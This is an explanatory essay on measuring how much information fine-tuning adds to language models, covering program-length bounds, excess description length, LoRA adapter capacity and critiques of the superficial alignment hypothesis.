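An arithmetic coder turns a text into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives the first three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The coder keeps half of the interval from 0 to 1 for the first token, a quarter of that half for the second, and an eighth of that quarter for the third. The final interval is 1/64 wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about 6 bits, plus one or two for rounding. A decoder with the same model can recover the tokens from that number. The code's length is essentially the model's loss on the text in bits, so the researchers saved time by adding up the losses instead of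 running the coder.

A data program stores compressed training examples. It decompresses a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. As with Alice and Bob's labels in Voita and Titov's measure, later batches take fewer bits because the model has learned from the earlier ones. The mathematics dataset, MetaMath, has 395,000 examples but takes up about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or 76 bits per example, probably because it contains many variations on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K.

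This length includes every unpredictable choice of wording in the examples, whether or not it helps the model learn. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length, which subtracts the bits that the trained model would still need to encode new labels.

A parameter program stores the weights of a trained adapter. Standard LoRA adapters take 16 bits per weight. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many weights to keep and how precisely to store them. An adapter with 8,192 weights takes 131,072 bits at 16 bits per weight, but 32,768 bits at 4 bits per weight.

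A prompt program stores a compressed prompt and puts it before every input. The researchers tried prompts that contain only examples, and URIAL prompts, which add an explanation of the task to two examples.

The program's length also includes its Python script. The scripts took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, which is a tiny share of a program with megabytes of adapter weights but a large share of one with a short prompt.

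### Performance with a few thousand bits

The experiments used SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, which all have public weights and training data. For each, the researchers took the last checkpoint of the first stage of pretraining, before the developers began preparing the model for use as an assistant.

The researchers chose GSM8K, FLORES-200 and IFEval as tasks. FLORES-200 tests translation, here from English to French, and is scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. IFEval tests whether a response follows rules that a program can check, such as "use only lowercase". For each method, they varied settings such as the number of examples and the learning rate, then kept the programs that no other program beat on both length and score.

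Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2 percent. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU.

Much of each program is the script. Even the shortest script would take up nearly half of the 4,358 bits. If the prompting script took 3,704 bits, as the paper's list of sizes suggests, the prompt had only about 650 bits in the mathematics program and fewer than 300 in the translation program. So few bits seem unlikely to teach a model arithmetic or French, but they could easily tell it what kind of answer to give.

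Further improvement requires a much longer program. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one ImageNet photograph. That is about 275 times as many bits for another 6 points. On IFEval, all three models needed slightly more than 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores.

Each kind of program did best over a different range of lengths:

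| Program length | Best kind of program | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Prompt | A few compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation |
| Medium | Data | A compressed subset of the training examples |
| Longest | Parameter | The weights of a trained adapter |

On this account, the three seemingly unrelated kinds of evidence for the hypothesis are three ways of searching for short programs, and each finds the best programs at a different budget. The exact boundaries vary with the model and the task.

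SmolLM3's performance on GSM8K leveled off only when the program reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Storing every weight of a 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes about that much space, so the program appears to contain a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. This bound is probably far too high, because the training data take only 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training run exactly would be over 1,600 times shorter.

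Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work on compressing fine-tuned models. *BitDelta* (2024) stores the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version in about one bit per parameter, and treats this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. But for SmolLM3, one bit per parameter is 3 × 10⁹ bits, a hundred times the size of the mathematics dataset, and fine-tuning can't have added more information than the data and the training script contain.

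### The effect of post-training

The same curves can be drawn for one model at different points in its training. With random weights, no program the researchers tried got Olmo3 7B above 1.1 percent on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, the best program reached 67.6 percent and was about 5 × 10⁶ bits long. The pretrained model's best score on IFEval required a program of about 2.5 × 10⁷ bits.

After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10⁴ bits made little difference to scores. The program length needed for a top score had therefore fallen by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The best scores also rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval.

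Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer this as a precise meaning for the idea that post-training brings out what a model learned in pretraining. They caution that the post-training data of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. This could explain part of the drop, so they ran further experiments on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The checkpoints also differ by the training done between the first stage of pretraining and post-training, which may account for some of the drop. In these intermediate stages, SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens and Olmo3 7B on about 150 billion. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion.

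More generally, conditional complexity counts only what the program adds to the weights, so it leaves out whatever post-training has already written into them, including abilities the pretrained model lacked. The program that Olmo3 7B needed for GSM8K was about 625 kilobytes long. Its developers post-trained the Olmo3 family on about 180 gigabytes of text, which could have added much new material to the weights.

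The better evidence that post-training elicits existing skills is the pretrained model's own curve, where a 625-kilobyte program was enough to reach 67.6 percent. There is no such evidence for higher scores. SmolLM3 scored 82.8 percent after post-training, and no program in the experiments brought the pretrained version close to that.

### Scores that keep rising with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to include the claim that a few examples can saturate a model's performance on a task. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples and tested them on mathematics, multi-step questions, code and instruction following.

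The scores followed a power law. If P is the score in percent and D the number of examples, then

P = a × D^(1/c)

where a and c depend on the model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and c is 7.66. The formula gives about 36 percent with 100 examples, 48 percent with 1,000 and 62 percent with all 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by about 1.09. If the trend continued, 90 percent would take about 124,000 examples. At about 280,000 the formula passes 100 percent, so the curve must eventually bend, but it didn't level off within the range they tested.

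Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error to see what the additional examples were improving. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. This is probably their best evidence against the idea that fine-tuning changes only style.

They also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, r² (the share of variation that a straight line explains) was 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for formatting errors. With only four versions of the model, that difference is weak evidence.

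Raghavendra and colleagues also examined the evidence in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-tuned model scored 14.7 percent on GSM8K and the math-tuned model scored 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the prompt from *LIMA*, it chose the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4 percent of the time and the math-tuned model's 0.24 percent. A judge that favors chatty answers can overlook errors, so the win rates that supported the original hypothesis are weak evidence about mathematical ability.

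Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the success level for this reason. On their GSM8K curves, the best scores require far longer programs than good scores do, so they don't dispute that performance keeps rising.

The reply reconciles the findings by giving up a prediction. Under the formal version, the number of examples a model needs to reach its best score no longer counts against the hypothesis. Since nobody has fixed how small b or how high δ must be, it is difficult to say what result would count against it.

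### A short program can still teach

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested knowledge that a model couldn't have had. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ends, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, the direct question might be "Who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?" and the two-step question "Who is the father of the artist who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?"

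They compared the base model with a version that they had first fine-tuned on multi-step questions about older facts. These are the scores, in percent, before and after each model received the new facts:

| Condition | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Fine-tuned, direct | Fine-tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Training on the facts | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| The relevant fact in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

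The researchers must have taught the models most of these facts, because the events happened after pretraining ended. But the program that supplies them could be quite short. "Miley Cyrus" takes 88 bits as plain text, so 100 answers of that length take fewer than 9,000 bits, and a model could compress them further. The programs that adapt Olmo3 to mathematics are in the same size range.

The formal hypothesis handles this case by requiring that the task be complex. If the test uses the direct questions in their exact wording, a table of about 10,000 bits can answer them all without a model, so C(T_δ) is low and the model can't shorten the program by much.

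The two-step questions are a more mixed case because each answer depends on a new fact and on an older one, such as who the singer's father is, that the model may have learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on older questions also improved the model's use of the new facts, although it couldn't have supplied them.

### When post-training uses more compute

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer a second critic, Nathan Lambert, who accepts much of the elicitation view. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares a base model to the chassis of a racing car, which a team keeps for a season while improving everything around it. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose developers raised its average benchmark score from 35 to 48 by changing only the post-training.

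He nonetheless calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. He accepts that a few thousand examples can greatly change how a model answers, but says such changes don't always carry over to harder skills. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for instance, can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and can raise its scores on many other reasoning tests. In his view, a change with such large effects isn't superficial.

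Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an earlier version of the argument, discusses the opposing view that post-training teaches specific skills. The supporting example is OpenMathInstruct 2, where mathematics scores kept improving with up to 14.3 million training instructions. The post responds that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems later did much better. It also acknowledges that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new to a model.

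In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert now expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training, the kind that specializes a model. He notes that the compute used for post-training has grown greatly, and that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model.

However, his numbers measure compute, which program length doesn't count. A long training run can end in a small change. Morris and colleagues, for example, used 90,000 sampled responses to produce an update of 26 bytes. Heavier post-training could mean that developers are adding more to the model or searching harder for a short program. To tell which is true of a frontier model, we would need a cost curve for its base model, and the published curves only cover models up to 32 billion parameters.

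### Small changes and shallow changes

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by where a change happens in the network. The last layer of a language model multiplies its final internal vector by a matrix to get a score for every token. Chen and colleagues changed only this matrix in Llama-2 base models, which could alter the model's choice of words but not how it processed the text. They trained the matrix to match the token probabilities of the corresponding chat model, because data from elsewhere might have added knowledge that the chat model didn't have.

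They call whatever the new matrix captures superficial knowledge. Here are the results in percent, where a lower score is better on the two safety tests:

| Model | School mathematics | Truthful and informative answers | Toxic responses | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 34 | 77 | 66 |
| 7B with new output layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B chat | 23.0 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 23 | 85 | 80 |
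| 13B with new output layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 13B chat | 32.4 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement on the safety tests, 78 percent of the improvement on truthfulness, and 58 percent of the improvement on mathematics. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, and the new layer removed nearly all of that difference. Once an answer began with "To find the total cost", the base model could often continue the way the chat model would.

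In one example, the altered model set up a bakery problem correctly but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning needs changes deeper in the network, so alignment isn't entirely superficial.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that changing the output layer is a poor way to get a short program. In Llama-2-7B, that layer is a 32,000 × 4,096 matrix, and its 131 million numbers take about 2 × 10⁹ bits at 16 bits each. When they tried the method with Olmo3 7B on GSM8K, it gave a long program and low accuracy compared with their other programs. They also see no reason to treat knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can extract it. Researchers had already debated this issue about probes.

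I think both sides are right about what they measured. Chen and colleagues show that changing the choice of words isn't enough to reach the chat model's full score in mathematics. Their result is compatible with a short program reaching that score by acting deeper in the network. For example, a prompt of a few hundred bits affects every layer without changing any weights.

### How tight the bounds are

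All the lengths in these experiments are upper bounds, since the complexity itself is uncomputable. There is reason to suspect some are far above the true minimum.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters on demonstrations, while Morris and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much smaller updates for the same gain. An update of 392 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Math from 65.5 to 86.0 percent on GSM8K. At 16 bits each, those parameters take 6,272 bits, less than the longest script Vergara-Browne and colleagues used. Qwen's specialized training in mathematics may account for part of this, so the result doesn't give a bound for Olmo3. It suggests, though, that a search limited to supervised training misses short programs.

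The precision of the stored numbers also matters. For updates smaller than a kilobyte, Morris and colleagues got more from each bit with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Ordinary file compression would also shorten the longest programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that it reduced the size of their full models by about 20 percent, but they left it out because it was slow.

They tried to improve their curves by combining two kinds of program. They trained a model on a small set of examples, recorded how each batch changed the weights, and learned a multiplier for each change in each layer. The program stored only the examples and the multipliers. In extensive experiments, this did no better than the existing programs. They say it remains unclear whether the curves are already close to the minimum or this idea didn't work.

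### What the length leaves out

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that switching to another general-purpose machine changes C(T_δ) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the task. The second machine can run any program written for the first if a simulator of the first machine is added to the program, so the constant is roughly the simulator's length.

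That constant can be larger than the program lengths being measured. The experiments treat Python and all its libraries, including one for arithmetic coding with language models, as part of the machine. If a bare machine needed 10 megabytes of library code to run the same programs, that would add 8 × 10⁷ bits, about 18,000 times the length of the 4,358-bit program. The absolute lengths of the shortest programs therefore mean little outside this setup. Comparisons between two models on the same machine are safer, because both lengths exclude the same code.

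The length also excludes the work of finding the program, which can be substantial, as the IFEval experiments show. IFEval has no training set, so the researchers had to make one. They took 15,000 instructions written for reinforcement learning and had Olmo3 32B Thinking write ten answers to each. This model had already gone through reinforcement learning on the same instructions. The researchers then used a checker to remove wrong answers and dropped duplicates, which left 37,000 examples.

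A parameter program for IFEval contains only the adapter trained on these examples, so its length doesn't count the 150,000 attempted answers or the training of the model that wrote them. Someone with the pretrained 7B model and no post-trained model to learn from could have a much harder time finding the same program.

The largest gap is the lack of a value for C(T_δ), the complexity without a model. I(T_δ; θ) can't be calculated without that value, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds for I(T_δ; θ). It can't be negative, and it can't exceed the length of the model's shortest description by more than a constant, because a program without access to the model could include that description. For Olmo3 32B, with 32 billion weights of 16 bits each, these bounds place I(T_δ; θ) between zero and about 5 × 10¹¹ bits.

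Small models can lower the upper bound on C(T_δ). Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 73.6 percent on MATH500. Its weights take about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ bits, so with the same free libraries, the complexity of MATH500 at that success level can't be much more than that. But showing that a larger model contains a great deal of information about the task would require a lower bound, and the failure of training from random weights doesn't provide one.

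## Cost as information absorbed during training

Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL), a measure that counts only the information in the training labels that improves the model's predictions on new examples.

### The sender and the receiver

Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a language model and wants Bob to have a copy. Sending the new weights could take billions of bits. But Bob already has the pretrained model and all the training inputs, and they have agreed on a training algorithm, down to the learning rate and the random seed. He lacks only the labels (the correct outputs).

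Alice sends the labels one at a time. She encodes each label with the current model's probabilities, then she and the receiver both train their copies of the model on it before she sends the next. This method is called prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". Voita and Titov used it for probes, where only a small classifier is trained, but here Alice and the receiver train the language model itself.

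Let θᵢ be the model's weights after i examples and ℓ(θ; x, y) the loss on one example. The length of the whole message, the prequential description length, is

MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n training examples. Each label is scored before the model trains on it, so the total is the area under the loss curve during the first pass over the data. Later passes add nothing to the message, because Bob already has the labels.

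Now let θ* be the final weights and L_test(θ*) their average loss on fresh examples from the same source. The final model would need n × L_test(θ*) bits to encode n new labels. EDL is the difference:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Suppose Alice sends five labels using 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, for a total of 8 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits per label. Five new labels would take 2.5 bits at that loss, so the EDL is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 bits. Subtracting the final test loss from each label's loss and adding the results gives the same total, 3.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 5.5 bits.

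A few variations on this example show how the measure behaves:

| Case | Bits for each label | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns quickly | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Each label also contains 10 unpredictable bits | 14, 12, 11, 10.5, 10.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| The model already predicts well | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The model learns nothing | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
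| Later passes damage the model | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | −2 |

The second row has a message of 58 bits instead of 8, but the same EDL, because the subtraction removes the unpredictable part. The next two rows show that an EDL of zero is ambiguous unless you know how much the model improved.

For a given improvement, EDL mostly reflects how many examples the learning takes. Suppose two models both start at a loss of 4 bits per label and end at 0.5. If one gets there after a single example and the other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, the first has an EDL of 3.5 bits and the second about 1,750 bits.

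### When the measure is positive

Training should not, on average, destroy predictive information, so we expect EDL to be at least zero. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is at least zero if the training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution and no update raises the expected loss on fresh examples. The model has not yet been trained on example i when it predicts label i, so its expected loss there equals its expected loss on any fresh example. The expected EDL is therefore a sum of differences between the expected loss of an earlier model and that of the final model, and none of these differences is negative.

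Real training can break the second condition. A large learning rate can make the loss swing, and too many passes over a small dataset can make the model memorize it and do worse on new examples. Even under good conditions, a single measurement can be slightly negative by chance.

Chance also matters for small positive values. The formula multiplies the test loss by n, so with 10,000 training examples an error of 0.01 bits in the test loss shifts EDL by 100 bits. This error could exceed the EDL itself when a behavior takes only a few bits to elicit.

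EDL divided by the number of examples, n, is the average loss during training minus the final loss. In the five-label example, that is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 bits, while the total improvement is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 bits. EDL per example is therefore a lower bound on the total improvement whenever training satisfies Donoway and colleagues' condition, although they describe EDL as an upper bound on improvement.

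EDL adapts an earlier measure from Whitney and colleagues, surplus description length (SDL), which subtracts n times the lowest loss the model could possibly reach, L*. The two are related by

EDL = SDL − n × (L_test(θ*) − L*)

If the best possible loss in the example were 0.3, SDL would be 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 bits. EDL can never be the larger of the two, and it is easier to compute because nobody has to know L*. The difference per example vanishes if training approaches the best possible loss, though the difference in total may not. For instance, if the final loss exceeds L* by 1/√n bits, the totals differ by 100 bits at n = 10,000. (Two formulas in the main text of the paper contain slips here, which its appendix corrects.)

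### Dependence on the training algorithm

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model and dataset. Donoway and colleagues give the example of two runs of gradient descent on the same problem, one with a learning rate ten times smaller. Both may reach the same final loss, but the slower run has high losses for longer and so a larger EDL. They consider this dependence desirable because training procedures differ in how efficiently they use data, and they advise keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons.

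EDL depends on training settings, which makes it harder to tell whether a behavior was latent. A badly chosen learning rate can make elicitation look like teaching. A large batch can do the same, because the model encodes every example in a batch before it updates. If one example is enough to lower the loss from 4 bits to 0.5, training on one example at a time gives an EDL of 3.5 bits, while a first batch of 64 gives 64 × 3.5 = 224 bits. Showing that a behavior took only a few bits to elicit therefore requires very small batches at the start.

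One could turn EDL into an elicitation cost by fixing a success level and finding the smallest EDL of any training run that reaches it. The permitted algorithms would need limits, because EDL doesn't count the information in the algorithm Alice and Bob agree on. Without limits, an algorithm that ignores the data and writes a finished solution into the model after the first example would get a tiny EDL.

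### Random labels and rare inputs

Donoway and colleagues use five toy models to show how EDL should behave. In the simplest, every label is random. With four equally likely options, encoding a new label takes 2 bits both before and after training, so a thousand labels take 2,000 bits and EDL is zero. The model may memorize all thousand, but this doesn't help it predict new ones.

The result assumes that the model starts with sensible probabilities, and a pretrained model may not. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so each sequence carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a sequence, because its probabilities were suited to ordinary text. A model that learned only which tokens could appear, and that they were equally likely,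 would save an average of 364 bits per new sequence. Its EDL would be well above zero even though the order of the tokens is random.

A second toy model concerns rules that apply to only some inputs. If learning a rule lowers the loss by Δ bits on a share π of the inputs, it lowers the average test loss by πΔ. For example, a rule that lowers the loss by 5 bits on 1 percent of inputs lowers the average by only 0.05 bits. A model could therefore gain a striking ability on a narrow class of requests with little change in its EDL on a broad test. Measuring EDL on the narrow class alone avoids this problem, which is another reason to state the range of inputs in advance.

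### Can one label give many bits?

To explain why a single example can have such a large effect, Donoway and colleagues imagine a learner that considers m rules equally likely. When it sees an example that fits only one of them, its uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ m bits to zero. They conclude that even a yes-or-no label can give log₂ m bits, and write that the mutual information between the label and the rule can be this large.

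That last statement is incorrect. Mutual information measures how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average, and it can't exceed the entropy of either. A yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so on average it gives at most 1 bit of information about the rule.

A single label can still be very surprising. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and for some input one rule predicts "yes" and the other 1,023 predict "no". The label "yes" has a probability of 1/1,024, takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the right rule. But the label will be "no" 1,023 times out of 1,024, which eliminates only one rule. On average, the label provides about 0.011 bits. An input that splits the rules in half provides one bit whichever label it gets, and ten inputs that each halve the remaining rules are enough to find the right one.

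The paper's formal proposition is more careful than the surrounding discussion. It caps one example's contribution to EDL at the smaller of log₂ m and log₂ of the number of possible labels. The 10-bit "yes" shows that even this cap holds only on average. The proposition's main case assumes that exactly one rule fits the example and that equal numbers of rules predict each label. Both can be true only if there are as many labels as rules, and then the two logarithms are equal and there is no puzzle to explain.

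The explanation of elicitation still holds, because demonstrations for language models are rarely yes-or-no labels. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, and choosing among eight ways to answer a question that are already familiar to the model takes only 3 bits. That choice can improve every later answer. If it saves 2 bits per answer, an example that supplied 3 bits saves 2,000 bits over a thousand answers.

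### Learning many separate things

The fourth toy model describes a task made up of K separate concepts, such as the meanings of K unfamiliar words. Each training example shows one concept, chosen at random. The model being trained has an extra loss of Δ bits on concepts it hasn't seen and none on those it has.

After n examples, the share of concepts still unseen is about e^(−n/K). The examples that introduced new concepts have added K(1 − e^(−n/K))Δ bits to the message. The average extra loss on new test examples is e^(−n/K)Δ, which the formula multiplies by n. Subtracting gives

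EDL ≈ Δ × [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n e^(−n/K)]

beyond whatever loss remains on familiar concepts. With 1,000 concepts and Δ = 5 bits, the values are:

| Training examples | Share of concepts seen | EDL (bits) | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 23 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1,321 | 1.32 |
| 1,790 | 83% | 2,671 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 4,998 | 0.50 |

At first, EDL grows with the square of the number of examples, because each additional concept also makes the final model better at predicting the earlier kinds of label. It levels off at KΔ, or 5,000 bits, once the model has seen every concept. EDL per example therefore rises and then falls. Donoway and colleagues place the peak near full coverage, but by their formula it comes at about 1.79K examples (1,790 here), when a sixth of the concepts are still missing. Seeing all 1,000 concepts would take about 7,500 examples on average.

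### Format before capability

The last toy model separates the format of an answer from its content. A model may learn within a few examples to write "The answer is" before a number, but need thousands to get the number right.

Suppose that format accounts for 10 bits of loss, which fall steadily to zero over 10 examples, and content accounts for another 10 bits, which fall steadily to zero over 1,000. The EDL per example is then about 5 bits with 10 examples, 1 bit with 100 and 5 bits with 1,000. An experimenter who stopped at 100 examples would see only a falling curve, although the model had learned just a tenth of the content.

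Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand with a few examples in the prompt. This works well when the answer is a number at the end of a line. It's harder for an essay or a long proof, where people can disagree about which parts are format and which are content.

### The two signatures

Donoway and colleagues derive a test for elicitation and teaching from these models. An experimenter trains the model on datasets of increasing size and plots EDL per example (or per label token) against dataset size.

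In elicitation, they expect the curve to fall from the start. The first examples establish how the model should respond, and later ones add little. Total EDL is small compared with the improvement in performance.

In teaching, they expect the curve to rise at first, because the model needs several pieces before any of them generalizes well, and to fall only once the model has most of them. Total EDL is large for the same improvement.

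Since both curves eventually fall, the experiment must include small datasets. In the model with 1,000 concepts, an experiment that started at 2,000 examples would miss the rise. The test must also require the model to improve, because a model that already shows the behavior will have a small EDL even though training elicits nothing latent.

The toy model also suggests a way for the test to fail. The toy model's curve rises because training has to settle many separate things, and the curve would have the same shape if a pretrained model already had a thousand abilities that each needed its own example to unlock. Conversely, a model that learns one new fact from one example produces a falling curve. The curve's shape is probably a more reliable sign for a broad skill than for a collection of separate abilities or a single fact.

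### Evidence from *Bits That Count*

The companion experimental study, *Bits That Count*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that the two regimes have distinct signatures across model families and sizes.

The specific figures come from a preview in the theory paper by Donoway and colleagues, which gives them as approximate ranges without error estimates. The preview lists Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. According to the preview, EDL per token falls steadily during elicitation and rises at first during teaching.

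As a control, the experimenters randomly permuted the labels, which keeps the same set of answers but breaks their connection to the questions. EDL dropped to nearly zero, so the original values didn't come from the amount of training alone. Because the permuted answers kept their format, the drop also suggests that learning the format contributed little to EDL in those tests.

The strongest evidence that the signatures depend on what a model has already learned comes from the pre-teaching experiment. Teaching the model multiplication beforehand reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100 and, according to the preview, changed the curve from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape.

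But the reduction applies only to training on the target task. The model still had to absorb the information needed for multiplication beforehand, so the total absorbed over both stages may not have fallen. A useful comparison would be a model that first learns an unrelated skill, since earlier fine-tuning might also speed up later training for reasons that have nothing to do with multiplication.

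### Bits per trained parameter

*Bits That Count* also uses EDL, divided by the number of trained parameters, to predict when LoRA adapters will do worse than full fine-tuning. (The experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* count parameters but don't measure the bits they absorb.) The preview reports that adapters begin to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and at more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. For an adapter with 3 million parameters, that is about 30,000 to 300,000 bits in elicitation and more than 3 million in teaching.

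The higher threshold is plausible as a storage limit. Tan and colleagues measured how much random data a LoRA adapter can memorize. They added up how far training reduced each sequence's code length below 704 bits, and took the largest total across dataset sizes. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. An adapter that has absorbed more than 1 bit of useful structure per parameter is therefore using a substantial part of its capacity.

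The lower threshold can't be a storage limit in the same sense, since it is roughly 20 to 340 times below what these adapters can hold. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for either threshold. The gap may arise because EDL omits whatever an adapter memorizes about its training examples that doesn't help with new ones. An adapter trained on random labels can be full while its EDL is zero. In elicitation, too, an adapter might fill up with the wording of particular answers, leaving little measured EDL per parameter. Checking this would require taking both measures on the same adapters.

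The number of parameters does not fix an adapter's capacity either. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, adapters of almost equal size stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the layers that process each position separately, and 2.03 when attached to attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the difference was more than fourfold. Measured capacity also depended on the length of training, and was 14 to 34 percent lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000.

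A small number of bits per parameter is therefore weak evidence of elicitation. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes a test in which LoRA adapters on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model learned sets of 10,000 13-digit numbers, some random and others real book identifiers. The adapters stored about 0.17 bits per parameter at rank 4 and 0.27 at rank 2. Both values are much closer to the elicitation threshold than to the teaching threshold, even though the random numbers can't have been latent in the model.

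### Compressing the finished adapter

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measure bits without reference to the path that training took. They train an adapter, compress it to various sizes and reload each version into the frozen base model. If L₀ is the base model's test loss, L_full the loss with the uncompressed adapter and L_r the loss at compressed size r, the share of the improvement that survives is

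(L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L_full)

The behavioral rate is the smallest tested size of the compressed adapter that keeps at least 90 percent of the improvement, divided by the number of values in the original adapter. A slow learning rate can inflate EDL without changing the final adapter, but it can't inflate the behavioral rate this way, because that is measured on the final adapter alone. The behavioral rate does depend on the compression method, so it is also an upper bound.

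With the amount of training held fixed, adapters trained on more distinct examples had higher rates, as expected if they had more to store. The rate also depended on the base model. When David and colleagues compared three datasets on seven base models, tagging financial reports had the lowest rate on six, and mathematics had the lowest on Qwen2.5-7B.

Keeping 90 percent of the gain in mathematics took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even though the second model has had specialized training in the subject and would seem to need less help. The measure uses a percentage of each model's own improvement, so a model with less left to gain may need more bits to keep 90 percent of a smaller amount. Rates for two models are hard to compare unless both also reach the same success level.

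In another experiment, David and colleagues used compression to separate useful bits from harmful ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions with correct final answers but explanations taken from other questions. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6 to 23.7 percent, but compressing the trained adapter raised it to 82.9 percent. Explanations of the wrong problems are very unlikely to have taught the model better reasoning, so the gain over the original model looks like elicitation. Harmful changes in the uncompressed adapter had hidden this gain.

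### What the bits leave out

EDL isn't the length of any message that Alice could send. In the five-label example, Bob needs all 8 bits to rebuild the model, and Alice can't send only the 5.5 that mattered. *Requential Coding* (2026) criticizes prequential codes for recording the exact data sequence regardless of how much the model learns from it. In its alternative, the model being trained (the student) generates candidate examples and a teacher model selects among them. The message records only the selections, which take bits where teacher and student disagree. This keeps most of the unpredictable wording out of the message, so nothing has to be subtracted later.

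Such a code might also work for reinforcement learning, which Donoway and colleagues leave to future work. Their definition applies to supervised fine-tuning, where every input comes with a label. Reinforcement learning has no fixed list of labels for Alice to send.

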